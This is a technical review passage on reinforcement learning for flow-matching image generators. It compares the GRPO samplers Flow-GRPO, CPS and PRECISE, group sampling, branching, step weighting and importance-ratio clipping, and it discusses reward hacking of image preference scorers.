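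*Reward Score Matching* (2026), which puts many reward-based training methods into a common form, writes the mean of a CPS step as a weighted sum of x_t and the score. The weight on x_t works out to (1 − s)/(1 − t), the same as in Flow-GRPO's step, so the two samplers differ only in the weight on the score and the amount of fresh noise they add.

In Wang and Yu's sample images, the SDE sampler leaves visible noise that grows with the noise scale, while CPS gives clean pictures at every setting. They argue that reward models for aesthetics and human preference rank the noisy images wrongly, which misleads training, but they do not measure how often the ranking changes. Liu and colleagues, in contrast, say that their own low-quality training images speed up learning, because GRPO needs only relative scores. Both could be right. If noise lowers every score in a group by the same amount, subtracting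 the group mean removes the effect, so noise does harm only if it changes the differences between the images' scores.

The training results give Wang and Yu's argument some support:

| Reward and model | Before training | Euler SDE sampler | CPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| PickScore, FLUX.1-schnell | 21.86 | 23.39 | 23.78 |
| PickScore, FLUX.1-dev | 22.06 | 23.90 | 24.25 |
| HPSv2, FLUX | 0.304 | 0.364 | 0.377 |
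| Text rendering, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 0.579 | 0.966 | 0.975 |
| GenEval with KL term, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 0.63 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

The Euler sampler is DanceGRPO's for HPSv2 and Flow-GRPO's for the other rewards. CPS has a clear lead on the two preference scores but little or none on the rule-based rewards. Noise may disturb judgements of appearance more than it disturbs an object detector, which would explain the difference. But the rule-based scores are also close to their maximum, which leaves little room for improvement. Wang and Yu report that CPS reached its final GenEval score sooner.

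CPS and Flow-GRPO differ in more than the cleanliness of their images. CPS adds different amounts of fresh noise, and its η is not on the same scale as Flow-GRPO's a. Wang and Yu also drop the denominator 2σ_t²Δ from the log-probability, since it would be zero in the last step, and use −‖x_s − μ_θ‖², so the ratio is no longer a true ratio of probabilities. CPS did not converge when they kept a denominator of 2σ_t². When they removed the denominator from Flow-GRPO as well, it learned faster at first but finished with about the same reward, so this change alone probably does not explain CPS's higher scores. *LaDi-RL* (2026), which uses CPS for reasoning in language models, also argues for dropping the denominator because it puts too much weight on late, low-noise steps at the expense of the more varied early ones.

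### Preserving the distribution as well as the noise level

Zou and colleagues object that CPS keeps the right amount of noise but not the right distribution of images. The expected clean image x̂_0 is an average, and averaging removes variation. Suppose a pixel is equally likely to be −1 or +1, and the noisy image doesn't indicate which. Then x̂_0 is 0, and if CPS replaces all the noise in a step to s = 0.8, the pixel's variance is 0.8² = 0.64. The correct value is 0.68, because the clean pixel should contribute another 0.2² = 0.04. The missing variance is largest where the noisy image leaves the clean image most uncertain. Zou and colleagues also show the bias in a toy problem with data on two rings, where it persists to the end of sampling.

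Their own sampler, also called PRECISE, treats x̂_0 as fixed during each step and solves the SDE exactly under that assumption. Unlike Flow-GRPO's step, this lets the score term act on the fresh noise as it arrives. The result is

x_s = (1 − s)·x̂_0 + s·ρ·x̂_1 + s·√(1 − ρ²)·z, with ρ = [s(1 − t) / (t(1 − s))]^(η²/2)

This formula also preserves the total noise level, since ρ² and 1 − ρ² add up to 1. As the steps get smaller, ρ approaches 1, so a small step replaces only a little of the old noise, whereas CPS replaces the same share however small the step is. PRECISE therefore loses no variation in the limit of small steps, though it still loses some at the ten or so steps used in training. The rule also avoids the infinite σ_t at t = 1, because ρ is zero there and the first step replaces all the starting noise.

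The following figures are calculated from the formulas and again assume exact predictions. They use ten equal steps and each sampler's default setting (a = 0.7, η = 0.7 for CPS and η = 1.5 for PRECISE).

| Step | Correct noise level | Flow-GRPO: fresh noise | Flow-GRPO: total noise | CPS: fresh noise | PRECISE: fresh noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 to 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
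| 0.5 to 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.31 |
| 0.1 to 0 | 0 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0 | 0 |

In the first two steps, CPS and PRECISE add more fresh noise than Flow-GRPO and still end at the correct noise level. Any advantage they have in training could therefore come from more exploration, cleaner images or both.

To check the assumption that x̂_0 is fixed, Zou and colleagues ran Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on eight prompts and compared single steps with a reference that divided each step into 400 substeps. The average error over the eight interior steps was 0.048 for PRECISE and 0.485 for the Euler method. The gap narrowed toward the end of sampling, where x̂_0 changes faster. Both samplers used η = 1.5, about twice Flow-GRPO's noise scale, so the test overstates Flow-GRPO's error at its usual setting.

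They then trained the model on PickScore, CLIP score and HPS together, without a KL term. With 10 steps per image, the final PickScore was 23.24 for Flow-GRPO's sampler, 23.67 for CPS and 23.75 for PRECISE. With 30 steps, the scores were 23.23, 23.29 and 23.42, respectively. CPS's lead over Flow-GRPO shrank from 0.43 to 0.06, as expected if the Euler method's large steps are the main problem. However, the 30-step runs also had only a third as many iterations. On FLUX.2 Klein with 20 steps, CPS finished slightly below Flow-GRPO (22.49 against 22.59), while PRECISE reached 22.79.

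A better sampler may also tolerate more noise. Training with PRECISE on PickScore gave similar results for η between 1.0 and 2.0 and worse results only at 0.5 and 2.5. Flow-GRPO's noise schedule has the same shape, and Liu and colleagues found no benefit from raising η above 0.7. The rewards were different, so the ranges are not strictly comparable, but some of the harm Liu and colleagues saw from high noise probably came from the Euler method rather than from exploration.

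### Effects on reward hacking and diversity

Cleaner samples remove one source of error from the reward, but they do not correct for what the reward fails to measure. Wang and Yu acknowledge that images from models trained on PickScore and HPS often contain too much detail, which they describe as a way to "hack" the reward model. A sampler that raises the proxy reward faster may also bring on reward hacking sooner. PRECISE matched the best earlier sampler's training rewards in 13% to 53% less time, but its gains on held-out metrics were much less clear. In the 10-step runs, Flow-GRPO's sampler had the highest ImageReward score (1.627 against 1.615 for PRECISE) and CPS had the highest aesthetic score. In the 30-step runs, PRECISE led the other stochastic samplers on all three held-out metrics by small margins.

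These experiments do not establish how the noise scale affects diversity after training. All four teams varied the noise scale and reported rewards, but none measured how much the trained model's images differed across seeds. Liu and colleagues say that more noise increases diversity among the images sampled during training, but the finished model usually runs with the ODE sampler, which adds no fresh noise. The noise schedules are also set in advance, so the sampler adds as much noise at the end of training as at the beginning, even if the images have converged.

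Raising the noise scale could either increase or reduce the diversity of the model's images. More noise exposes the model to a wider range of high-scoring images, which might help it keep producing several kinds of picture for each prompt. But up to a point, more noise also makes the reward rise faster, so the model may settle on one kind of picture sooner. A fair test would train the same model at several noise scales, stop each run at the same PickScore, and compare the Vendi scores of images from the ODE sampler.

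## Sampling the group: size, starting noise and shared prefixes

GRPO can learn only from differences between images in the same group. The noise scale affects how large those differences are, and the design of the group affects where they come from. Images can start from separate noise or the same noise, and they can follow the same path for several steps before they separate.

### Group size

Flow-GRPO samples 24 images for each prompt and DanceGRPO samples 12. With more images, the group mean is a better estimate of the model's average reward on that prompt. If the rewards are independent, the estimate is typically off by 0.29 standard deviations with 12 images, 0.20 with 24 and 0.06 with 256.

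A larger group is also more likely to include rare successes. If one image in 20 spells a sign correctly, the chance of getting at least one correct sign is 46% in a group of 12 and 71% in a group of 24. The same applies to unusual compositions that score well, which training can reinforce only if they appear in the sample.

Compute grows in proportion to the number of images. On FLUX, each extra image in DanceGRPO takes 25 network evaluations to sample and another 15 to train on, because Xue and colleagues update the model on a random 60% of the steps.

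In *BranchGRPO*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) reduce this computation by letting images share part of their sampling path. They trained FLUX.1-dev on HPS-v2.1 with groups of 16, 81 and 256 images, and larger groups reached higher rewards. With 81 images, one training step took 680 seconds, compared with more than 3,500 for DanceGRPO. However, larger groups also meant more images per iteration, so the experiment does not show that a large group is better than spending the same computing time on more prompts. They measured only reward, so the effect of group size on the trained model's diversity is unknown.

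### Training on the best and worst images

Another way to use a large sample is to train on only part of it. Xue and colleagues generated pools of 16, 64 and 256 images per prompt with Stable Diffusion v1.4, then trained on the 8 with the highest rewards and the 8 with the lowest. The pool of 16 served as the baseline because all its images were used. The reward rose faster with larger pools.

This is probably because the selected images differ more clearly in reward. If rewards follow a normal distribution, the best 8 average about 0.8 standard deviations above the mean in a pool of 16, 1.6 in a pool of 64 and 2.2 in a pool of 256, and the worst 8 are equally far below it. The update takes the same amount of compute for each pool size, but the largest pool requires generating 16 times as many images as the smallest and discarding 240 of them. Xue and colleagues therefore leave the technique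 as an optional extension.

The selection might also encourage reward hacking. Images that the scorer overrates are more likely to reach the top 8, and a pool of 256 is more likely than a smaller one to contain a badly overrated image. Xue and colleagues report only the reward curves for this experiment, so readers can't tell whether the selection caused hacking or reduced diversity.

### Whether images share their starting noise

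DDPO starts each image from its own noise, and so does Flow-GRPO, according to its equations. DanceGRPO instead uses one starting noise for the whole group. Xue and colleagues say that separate noises always led to reward hacking and unstable training in video generation. Their published example comes from HunyuanVideo, with a prompt for a splash of water in a clear glass. They show no equivalent comparison for FLUX or Stable Diffusion, so the case for sharing noise in image training rests largely on a video result.

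There is also a general argument for sharing the starting noise within a group, which is that the model does not choose this noise and some starts tend to score higher than others. Suppose images from one start usually score 0.8 and images from another usually score 0.6. In a mixed group with a mean of 0.7, a poor continuation of the first start might score 0.75 and get a positive advantage, while a good continuation of the second might score 0.65 and get a negative one. Such errors tend to cancel over many groups, but they make each update less reliable. When all the images share a start, their differences come entirely from the fresh noise that the sampler adds.

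How different those images can be depends on the noise schedule. The sampler gradually replaces the shared noise, and with DanceGRPO's constant noise scale ε the correlation between the noise in two images from the same start is

exp(−ε²·(1/t − 1))

This calculation assumes exact predictions and the same clean image. With ε = 0.3, the correlation is 0.98 at t = 0.8 and 0.91 at t = 0.5. Since the early steps mostly determine the layout, images in a DanceGRPO group probably have similar layouts, and the update mainly compares finer features. The same calculation for Flow-GRPO's schedule, with ten equal steps and the second timestep in the first step's denominator, gives correlations of 0.21 and 0.08 at those times. Sharing the starting noise would therefore restrict the images much less in Flow-GRPO.

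In *TempFlow-GRPO*, He, Fu and colleagues (2025) generate six images from each of four starting noises, keeping the total at 24, and calculate advantages separately for each start. This grouping gave the highest PickScore in their tests on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and added about 2 percentage points on GenEval. They also tried two starts with 12 images each and six starts with four. More starts made the reward rise faster at first, but more images per start gave better results later.

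Sharing the starting noise also means that training never directly compares images from different seeds. Comparing them does not by itself keep the images from becoming alike, because the usual rewards score each image separately. Different seeds produced similar images after DanceGRPO training with shared noise, and also after Liu and colleagues trained on PickScore without a KL term.

### How branching assigns credit

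Ordinary GRPO gives every sampling step the same advantage. If an image has a good layout but a badly drawn hand, the low score counts against the steps that produced the layout as much as those that produced the hand. *Alleviating Sparse Rewards by Modeling Step-Wise and Long-Term Sampling Effects* (2026) describes this as a mismatch, because the network's input includes the timestep but its training signal does not depend on it. The paper instead calculates separate rewards for individual steps, including their longer-term effects.

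Branching deals with the same problem by comparing several continuations of one noisy image. In its simplest form, the procedure is:

1. Run the ODE sampler from the starting noise to a chosen step.
2. Take that step several times with different fresh noise, which gives several slightly cleaner images.
3. Finish each of them with the ODE sampler and score the results.
4. Use the differences in score to update the model at the branching step.

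The path before the branch is a shared prefix, and everything after the branch is deterministic, so any difference in score must come from the noise added at the branching step.

Flow-GRPO-Fast, a variant that Liu and colleagues include with their released code, branches at a randomly chosen step and trains on only one or two steps per image. This saves time in sampling and training. For example, with 24 images and ten sampling steps, branching after the sixth step takes six evaluations for the shared part and 24 × 4 for the rest, a total of 102 instead of 240.

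TempFlow-GRPO branches at each sampling step in turn. This gives each step its own comparison, but every branch must finish before the reward model can score it. He and colleagues estimate that sampling with ten steps takes about 4.5 times as much computation as in Flow-GRPO. Training was still faster overall. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium reached 0.95 on GenEval after about 2,000 training steps with TempFlow-GRPO, compared with 5,600 with Flow-GRPO. At higher resolutions, TempFlow-GRPO matched Flow-GRPO's final rewards in a third to a half of the training time.

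Branching accounts for only part of that improvement. At 1,200 training steps on GenEval, giving more weight to the noisier timesteps raised the score from 0.82 to 0.92, while branching contributed about 5 percentage points.

### Trees with several branching points

By default, BranchGRPO starts from one noise and splits each path in two at steps 0, 3, 6 and 9 of a 20-step process, producing 16 finished images, or leaves. Unlike in TempFlow-GRPO, the steps between splits can also be random.

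Li and colleagues score each branch by a weighted average of the rewards of its leaves, then calculate advantages among branches at the same depth. Suppose a small tree has equal weights, and branch A leads to images scoring 0.9 and 0.5 while branch B leads to images scoring 0.5 and 0.3. The branch averages are 0.7 and 0.4, so the early step that led to A has an advantage of 1 and the one that led to B has −1. The two images scoring 0.5 have the same advantage at the last split, about −0.23, but the early steps that led to them have opposite advantages. Ordinary GRPO would apply −0.23 to every step of both.

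The following results are for FLUX.1-dev, trained on HPS-v2.1 for 300 steps. "Evaluations" is the average number of network evaluations needed to sample one image.

| Method | Evaluations | Seconds per iteration | HPS-v2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained FLUX | – | – | 0.313 |
| DanceGRPO, all steps | 20 | 698 | 0.360 |
| DanceGRPO, 60% of steps | 20 | 469 | 0.353 |
| MixGRPO | 20 | 289 | 0.359 |
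| BranchGRPO, splits at 0, 3, 6, 9 | 13.68 | 493 | 0.363 |
| BranchGRPO, splits at 0, 4, 8, 12 | 11.56 | 416 | 0.359 |
| BranchGRPO, splits at 0, 5, 10, 15 | 9.44 | 340 | 0.354 |
| BranchGRPO, updates skipped on some steps | 13.68 | 314 | 0.369 |
| BranchGRPO with mostly deterministic steps | 13.68 | 148 | 0.363 |

The tree alone saves a moderate amount of time. The larger savings come from also training on fewer steps or making fewer steps random, which other methods can do without branching. Li and colleagues describe their fastest version as 4.7 times faster than DanceGRPO trained on every step. It is 3.2 times faster than DanceGRPO trained on its usual 60% of steps.

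The differences in reward are small. The abstract claims an improvement of up to 16% over DanceGRPO, but the best HPS score in the main comparison is 2.5% above DanceGRPO's score with all steps. The published settings list a single random seed, so some of the smaller differences in the table may be due to chance.

*Reward Score Matching* treats TempFlow-GRPO and BranchGRPO as two versions of the same estimator. Both evaluate a noisy image from several of its possible outcomes, but TempFlow-GRPO branches once from each point on a path, while BranchGRPO branches recursively. This suggests that branching improves credit assignment without correcting the reward. If the scorer gives oversaturated pictures higher scores, a more accurate comparison will more reliably identify the steps that produce them.

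### Why late branches produce similar images

At t = 0.3, a noisy image is 70% clean image and 30% noise. The main shapes are already visible, so branches from this point mostly share a layout and differ in texture and small details. A reward that depends on the number or position of objects will often give them nearly the same score.

He and colleagues measured this by adding fresh noise at only one step and using the ODE sampler for the others. Across 200 prompts with 24 images each, the standard deviation of PickScore within a group was highest when the noise was added in the first three steps, and close to zero by steps 6 to 8. In the BranchGRPO experiments, splits at steps 9, 12, 15 and 18 also gave lower rewards than earlier ones. Sharing more of the path therefore saves computation but reduces the reward differences within a group that the update depends on.

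Li and colleagues also varied how similar the fresh noise is between branches. Each branch b receives

ξ_b = (ξ_0 + s·η_b) / √(1 + s²)

where ξ_0 is noise common to all the branches, η_b is specific to one of them and s here sets the balance between the two. The correlation between branches is 1/(1 + s²), or 0.5 at s = 1, 0.2 at s = 2, 0.06 at s = 4 and 0.02 at s = 8. Training worked best at s = 4. It was slower at 1 and 2, which makes sense because the branches differ less. But at s = 8 it was unstable early on, which is harder to explain when the correlation has hardly changed since s = 4. That result may be an accident of the particular run.

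One test of whether branching harms diversity compared 4,096 images generated with DanceGRPO to 4,096 generated with BranchGRPO. The kernel inception distance, which measures how far apart two sets of images are in a vision network's features, was only 0.0057. With CLIP features, the distance was 0.00022.

This test cannot detect the similarity that branching creates. Li and colleagues prove that each individual leaf has the same distribution as an ordinary SDE sample, so large collections of the two could look alike even if the 16 images in every tree were almost identical. The paper doesn't report within-group diversity, which would require comparing leaves of the same tree, or final diversity, which would require comparing the trained model's images for the same prompt across seeds.

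Late branching might help preserve some diversity in the trained model. If the images in a group share a layout, comparing them provides little signal for favouring one layout over another. But the same network handles every timestep, so an update at a late step can still change what the model does at an early one. He et al. found that TempFlow-GRPO stayed closer to the reference model than Flow-GRPO did, as measured by KL divergence. This is encouraging, but KL divergence does not measure how similar the generated images are to one another.

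### How a small standard deviation amplifies noise

Because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, rewards of 0.301, 0.300 and 0.299 give the same advantages (1.22, 0 and −1.22) as rewards of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1.

*Pref-GRPO* calls this an illusory advantage. Suppose that errors in a reward model have a standard deviation of 0.01. If the true quality of the images in a group has a standard deviation of 0.03, errors account for 10% of the variance in the advantages. If the images become more alike and the true standard deviation falls to 0.01, that share rises to 50%. At 0.002, it is 96%, even though the advantages are as large as before.

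Some of these errors cancel out. A scorer might give a slightly darker background a higher score for one prompt and a lower score for another, and those updates are mostly wasted. A consistent bias is more serious. If the scorer always gives slightly more saturated images a slightly higher score, every group of similar images pushes the model toward saturation at full strength. *Pref-GRPO* reports oversaturated images from training on HPSv2 and attributes reward hacking partly to optimizing for such small score increases. Loss of diversity could therefore contribute to reward hacking, because other differences between the images become too small to outweigh the bias.

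Branching can make the amplification worse. When a BranchGRPO tree first splits in two, the advantages of the two branches are 1 and −1, unless their average rewards are equal or so close that the small constant in the denominator matters. TempFlow-GRPO also divides by a very small standard deviation when it branches late. The TempFlow-GRPO paper calculates that normalization makes the expected signal the same size at every step, however little the step affects the reward. The method's extra weight on noisier steps partly compensates for this.

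Despite these problems, dividing by the group's own standard deviation seems to help raise the reward. He and colleagues call a version of Flow-GRPO with group-wise standard deviations an improved baseline, and its final PickScore was about 0.7% higher than the original's. Dividing by a standard deviation below 1 also magnifies the reward, so the KL term carries less weight as the scores in a group get closer together.

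A reward with only two values avoids very small reward differences between images in a group. Xue and colleagues tried this with Stable Diffusion, giving images a reward of 1 if their HPS score exceeded 0.28 and 0 otherwise. Training still raised the reward. When every image in a group passes the threshold, the rewards are equal and there is no difference to amplify. But if 11 of 12 images pass, the one that fails gets an advantage of −3.32 and the others get 0.30 each, even if it barely missed the threshold.

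### Comparing images in pairs

*Pref-GRPO* replaces the scores with pairwise comparisons. A preference model compares the images in a group two at a time, and each image's reward is its win rate, the share of comparisons it wins. Comparing every pair takes 66 judgements for a group of 12 and 276 for a group of 24. The paper argues that the order of two images is more stable than the gap between their scores, and that shrinking or clipping the advantages would only reduce the problem.

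Win rates limit the influence of a single extreme score, but they do not automatically weaken the signal from a group of similar images. If the judge consistently ranks the three images that scored 0.301, 0.300 and 0.299 in that order, their win rates are 1, 0.5 and 0. Dividing by the standard deviation again gives advantages of 1.22, 0 and −1.22.

Random judgements have a similar effect. If a judge chose winners at random in a group of 24 identical-looking images, the win rates would have a standard deviation of about 0.10, compared with 0.30 for a consistent ranking. If GRPO divides by that standard deviation, the random win rates carry as much weight as the consistent ones. The pairwise method therefore helps to the extent that the judge's comparisons are more reliable than small differences in score. Letting the judge declare ties would address similar images more directly, because a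 group with only ties would produce no update.

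## Choosing which denoising steps to train

Branching makes a few steps random and trains the model on those. Without branching, a run still depends on three easily confused choices: how many steps the sampler takes to make a training image, which of those steps add fresh noise, and which contribute to the gradient. On FLUX, DanceGRPO takes 25 steps, adds noise at all of them and trains on 15. GRPO can leave a random step out of the gradient, but it cannot train on a deterministic step, because such a step has no usable probability.

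### Fewer sampling steps

In the Flow-GRPO paper, Liu and colleagues compared training on images generated in 40, 10 and 5 denoising steps. Going from 40 steps to 10 made training more than four times faster on GenEval, text rendering and PickScore, with no loss in final reward. The reduction in computation alone would account for roughly this speedup, since each image needs a quarter as many network evaluations. An image generated in 10 steps therefore seems to be about as useful for training as one generated in 40. Going from 10 steps to 5 halved the computation per image again but did not consistently speed up training and sometimes slowed it, so each image must have been less useful.

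The blur in ten-step images does little harm as long as it preserves the relative scores within a group, which it can do even if it lowers some scores more than others. Suppose the blur halves every score and then adds 0.1. Scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 become 0.55, 0.45 and 0.35, but the advantages are 1.22, 0 and −1.22 in both cases. Some rewards also depend little on fine detail. For example, if the prompt asks for four giraffes, a picture with three is still wrong when it is slightly blurred.

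Blur causes harm when it changes how the images rank, for instance by making small lettering illegible in some of them, or when it makes the images so similar that the scorer's errors outweigh the differences between them. Liu and colleagues show the blur in sample images but don't measure how often the 10-step and 40-step versions would be ranked the same way.

At test time the model takes 40 steps, including timesteps that the shorter training runs skipped, and the test results show that the improvement carries over. Blurred training images probably shift the comparison toward layout and colour and away from fine texture, though this is an inference. Liu and colleagues compared step counts only on reward and training time, and they did so without the KL term. Training without that term damaged image quality on GenEval, so runs with equal final reward may still differ in reward hacking or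 diversity.

### Training on part of the path

Xue and colleagues tested which steps should contribute to the gradient on HunyuanVideo-T2I, a version of the HunyuanVideo generator that makes a single frame. They compared five selections:

- the first 30% of steps, starting from noise
- a random 30%
- the last 40%
- a random 60%
- all steps

The first 30% of denoising steps contributed disproportionately to the improvement, but training on them alone gave a lower reward than training on every step. Xue and colleagues suggest that the model then gets too little training in late refinement. They chose to train on a random 60% of the steps throughout their experiments.

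Choosing steps at random gives each one the same chance of contributing, so on average the update points in the same direction as an update on all the steps. Random selection should therefore affect layout and detail in much the same proportion as full training. Each update is noisier but takes less compute. In the BranchGRPO comparison, random selection cut DanceGRPO's time per iteration by a third and slightly lowered the reward.

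Training only the early steps should change layout more, while training only the late steps should mostly change texture and finish. Xue and colleagues present their results as reward curves, which cannot show whether training only the early steps made the layouts more alike.

The comparison may also understate what late steps can learn. In DanceGRPO, the steps left out of the gradient still add noise. When the model trains only on the last 40% of steps, some of the differences in reward come from noise added earlier, but training attributes them to the late steps.

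### A moving window of random steps

*MixGRPO* avoids this problem by making the untrained steps deterministic. It uses the SDE sampler inside a window of consecutive steps and the ODE sampler everywhere else, and only the steps in the window contribute to the gradient. During training, the window moves from the noisy end of the path toward the finished image.

Sampling can switch between the ODE and SDE samplers partway because both give noisy images the same distribution at every timestep. Either sampler can therefore continue from a noisy image produced by the other. The paper proves that the mixed process also has this distribution, apart from errors caused by finite steps and the network's predictions.

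With a window of four steps on a 25-step path (an example, not MixGRPO's setting), each image still needs 25 evaluations for sampling but only 4 for training, compared with 15 when DanceGRPO trains on 60% of the steps. This is consistent with the BranchGRPO comparison, where MixGRPO took less time per iteration than that version of DanceGRPO and scored slightly higher.

The deterministic steps can also be larger, since training does not require their probabilities. According to the survey *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models*, the variant MixGRPO-Flash combines larger deterministic steps with a narrower window and cuts training time by 71% at similar reward. The survey also describes G²RPO, which replaces the window with one randomly chosen step at each iteration.

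What the model learns should depend on where the window is. As with early and late branches, the images being compared differ in layout if the window is early and mostly in detail if it is late. But if each image starts from different noise, the layouts already differ before a late window starts, and the late steps again get credit for differences they didn't cause.

The order in which steps are trained may also matter. A window that moves along the denoising path once trains layout first and detail last. This could limit how far layouts converge, but this is as uncertain as it is with late branching.

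### Grouping consecutive steps

Luo, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Principled RL for Flow Matching Emerges from the Chunk-level Policy Optimization*, keep random steps along the path but group consecutive ones into chunks. Their method is known as Chunk-GRPO, although the published paper calls it GCPO. It replaces the separate importance ratios of the n steps in a chunk with their geometric mean:

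ρ_chunk = (ρ_1 · ρ_2 · … · ρ_n)^(1/n)

For example, two steps with ratios of 1.3 and 0.9 both get a ratio of √(1.3 × 0.9) ≈ 1.08, and clipping treats them as one action. This smooths out differences between the steps' ratios.

The reason to choose which steps to train is that some of the steps that produce a good final image can be poor. Luo and colleagues checked this with a preference model that can judge noisy intermediate images. The final image was still the worse of two in 37% of cases where the model rated the step as better, and the better of two in 44% of cases where it rated the step as worse. Some of this disagreement probably comes from the preference model's errors. When Luo and colleagues used the same model to supply rewards for each step, the trained generator scored 0.348 on HPSv2, compared with 0.365 for ordinary DanceGRPO.

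Chunking only makes the updates within a chunk more uniform. It does not identify the poor steps, because every chunk still gets the advantage of the whole image. The method chooses chunk boundaries by measuring how quickly the noisy image changes from one step to the next, then grouping steps with similar rates of change. These rates vary along the denoising path, but their pattern is nearly the same across prompts.

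The following scores are for FLUX.1-dev trained on HPSv3, a newer preference model that uses a different scale from HPS-v2.1. Luo and colleagues trained for 150 steps with 12 images per group.

| Method | HPSv3 |
|---|---|
| Untrained FLUX | 13.804 |
| Flow-GRPO | 14.900 |
| DanceGRPO | 15.080 |
| MixGRPO | 15.128 |
| Chunk-GRPO, eight chunks of 2 steps | 15.115 |
| Chunk-GRPO, four chunks of 4 | 15.078 |
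| Chunk-GRPO, two chunks of 8 | 15.173 |
| Chunk-GRPO, one chunk of 16 | 15.142 |
| Chunk-GRPO, adaptive chunks | 15.236 |
| Chunk-GRPO, adaptive chunks, noisy steps favoured | 15.373 |

With equal chunks, the advantage over DanceGRPO is small and follows no clear pattern. Four chunks of four steps score no higher than DanceGRPO, although Luo and colleagues say chunking consistently does better. They give one score per setting and don't estimate how much repeated runs vary, so differences of a few hundredths may be due to chance.

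Adaptive chunks do better, but they also change how much each step counts. The objective gives every chunk the same weight and divides it equally among the chunk's steps. If eight steps form chunks of two and six, each step gets 1/4 of the total weight in the small chunk and 1/12 in the large one. Some of the improvement may therefore come from weighting certain steps more heavily rather than from smoothing the ratios.

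The last version in the table improves on untrained FLUX by more than Flow-GRPO does, and the difference matches the paper's headline gain of "up to 43%". Its improvement is 23% larger than DanceGRPO's, while the improvement with adaptive chunks alone is 12% larger than DanceGRPO's. In a user study, ten reviewers chose the best of three images, one from DanceGRPO and two from versions of Chunk-GRPO. They picked a Chunk-GRPO image 72.5% of the time, compared with the 66.7% expected from random choice.

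### Weighting steps by their noise

Even when all steps contribute, they don't contribute equally. In TempFlow-GRPO, He and colleagues calculate how strongly each step pulls on the network's predicted velocity. The gradient of a step's log-probability contains the fresh noise divided by σ_t√Δ, so steps with little noise get a large multiplier. With Flow-GRPO's noise schedule, the full factor is

(1/a + a/2) · √(Δ(1 − t)/t)

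For steps of equal size, √((1 − t)/t) is 0.33 at t = 0.9, 1 at t = 0.5 and 3 at t = 0.1. The gradient from the step at t = 0.1 therefore gets nine times the weight of the one at t = 0.9, although that step has much less influence on the final image.

He et al. multiply each step's loss by its noise level, σ_t√Δ, where Δ is the step size, and rescale the weights to average 1. The factor scaling each step's gradient then becomes proportional to Δ, so steps of equal size have equal influence on training. If the sampler takes larger steps near the clean image, those steps still count for more.

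This change raised TempFlow-GRPO's GenEval score more than branching did. It had a smaller effect on PickScore, which depends less on layout than GenEval does. This fits the idea that early steps settle layout.

The imbalance is largely specific to Flow-GRPO's noise schedule. With DanceGRPO's constant noise of 0.3 and 25 equal steps, the corresponding factor is 0.67 at t = 0.9, 0.70 at t = 0.5 and 0.94 at t = 0.1. Weighting steps by noise would have no effect there because the noise level is the same at every step. Results from one method may therefore not apply to the other, even when both nominally train on all steps.

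DanceGRPO picks the denoising steps it trains on uniformly. Luo and colleagues favour noisy steps with an optional "weighted sampling", which more often picks chunks of steps where the noisy image changes quickly, mainly the early ones. They based this on runs that each trained only one of four equal chunks. The noisier chunks gave larger improvements, but training on them became unstable, in one case after about 60 training steps.

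Weighted sampling raised HPSv3 from 15.236 to 15.373, as the table shows. But in models trained on CLIP score, it lowered GenEval from 0.69 to 0.67 and the score on DPG, a benchmark of detailed prompts, from 86.60 to 85.14. The sample images suggest that layouts got worse. For a prompt describing a woman's outfit, the version with weighted sampling left out her black loafers and drew only part of her trousers. Extra training on early steps can thus lead to reward hacking that affects layout rather than finish, raising a preference score while making pictures less faithful to their prompts.

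### The trade-off between layout and detail

Training the early steps can raise the reward most, but these steps are also where different seeds produce different compositions. Training that strongly favours high-scoring compositions will probably make them more alike. Concentrating on late steps should preserve more variety in layout, but it makes it easier for the model to exploit the reward through sharpness, colour and texture. This may be why training on a subset of mainly early steps slowed reward hacking in Qwen-Image-2.0-RL, although Xu and colleagues did not report whether the layouts became more alike.

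According to *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models*, DiverseGRPO keeps the model closer to the reference at early steps than at later ones. Its Vendi score, a measure of diversity, rose by 13% to 18% at similar image quality. The method also gives a bonus to images unlike the others in their group, so this is indirect evidence and does not isolate the effect of the early steps.

The choice of steps also matters after training. To limit reward hacking, Luo and colleagues generate their evaluation images with a hybrid sampler from MixGRPO, in which the trained model runs the first 30 of 50 steps and the original model runs the rest. This should remove some of the exaggerated texture that training introduces, but it keeps most of the trained model's layout, so it would do little to restore variety if the layouts had converged. Luo and colleagues do not measure diversity.

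All the HPSv3 scores in the table come from this hybrid sampler, so they do not measure how much reward hacking occurs when the trained model runs every denoising step. The comparison may also favour methods that train mainly on early steps, because what a model learned about the last 20 steps does not affect the images.

Hybrid sampling could also help show which denoising steps account for a trained model's loss of diversity. One set of images would use the trained model only for the early steps, and another only for the late steps. If the Vendi score fell mainly in the first set, the loss would come from how the model now chooses layouts. If it fell mainly in the second, that would suggest the images now share a similar surface look, which training on different late steps might prevent.

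## Importance ratios and why clipping can fail

GRPO clips each step's importance ratio to between 1 − δ and 1 + δ, which should keep any single update from changing the model too much. In flow-matching models, however, the ratio may almost never reach the upper limit, in which case clipping does not restrain updates toward high-scoring images.

Ratios move away from 1 because GRPO usually splits a batch of images into several parts and updates the model on one part at a time. From the second update on, the model differs from the one that generated the images.

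### The log-ratio of a Gaussian step

Let μ_old be the mean of a step under the model that sampled it, μ_θ the mean under the updated model, and w = σ_t√Δ the standard deviation of the fresh noise. With z as the Gaussian noise draw, the sampled image is x_s = μ_old + w·z. Both models use the same w, so the log-ratio is

log ρ = (‖x_s − μ_old‖² − ‖x_s − μ_θ‖²) / (2w²)

Writing d for the difference μ_θ − μ_old and substituting for x_s gives

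log ρ = (‖w·z‖² − ‖w·z − d‖²) / (2w²) = d·z/w − ‖d‖²/(2w²)

The first term has mean zero and variance ‖d‖²/w², and the second is constant. The log-ratio therefore has mean −k and variance 2k, where k = ‖d‖²/(2w²). *Flow-DPPO* (Ping, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) notes that k is also the exact KL divergence between the old and updated steps.

The ratio averages exactly 1 because a few large values offset many small ones. But its median is e^(−k), so most ratios fall below 1 as the model moves. With δ = 0.2 and k = 0.02, about 16% of ratios lie above the upper limit of 1.2 and 16% below the lower limit of 0.8. At k = 0.5, 25% lie above and 61% below, so clipping becomes lopsided, though many steps still exceed the upper limit.

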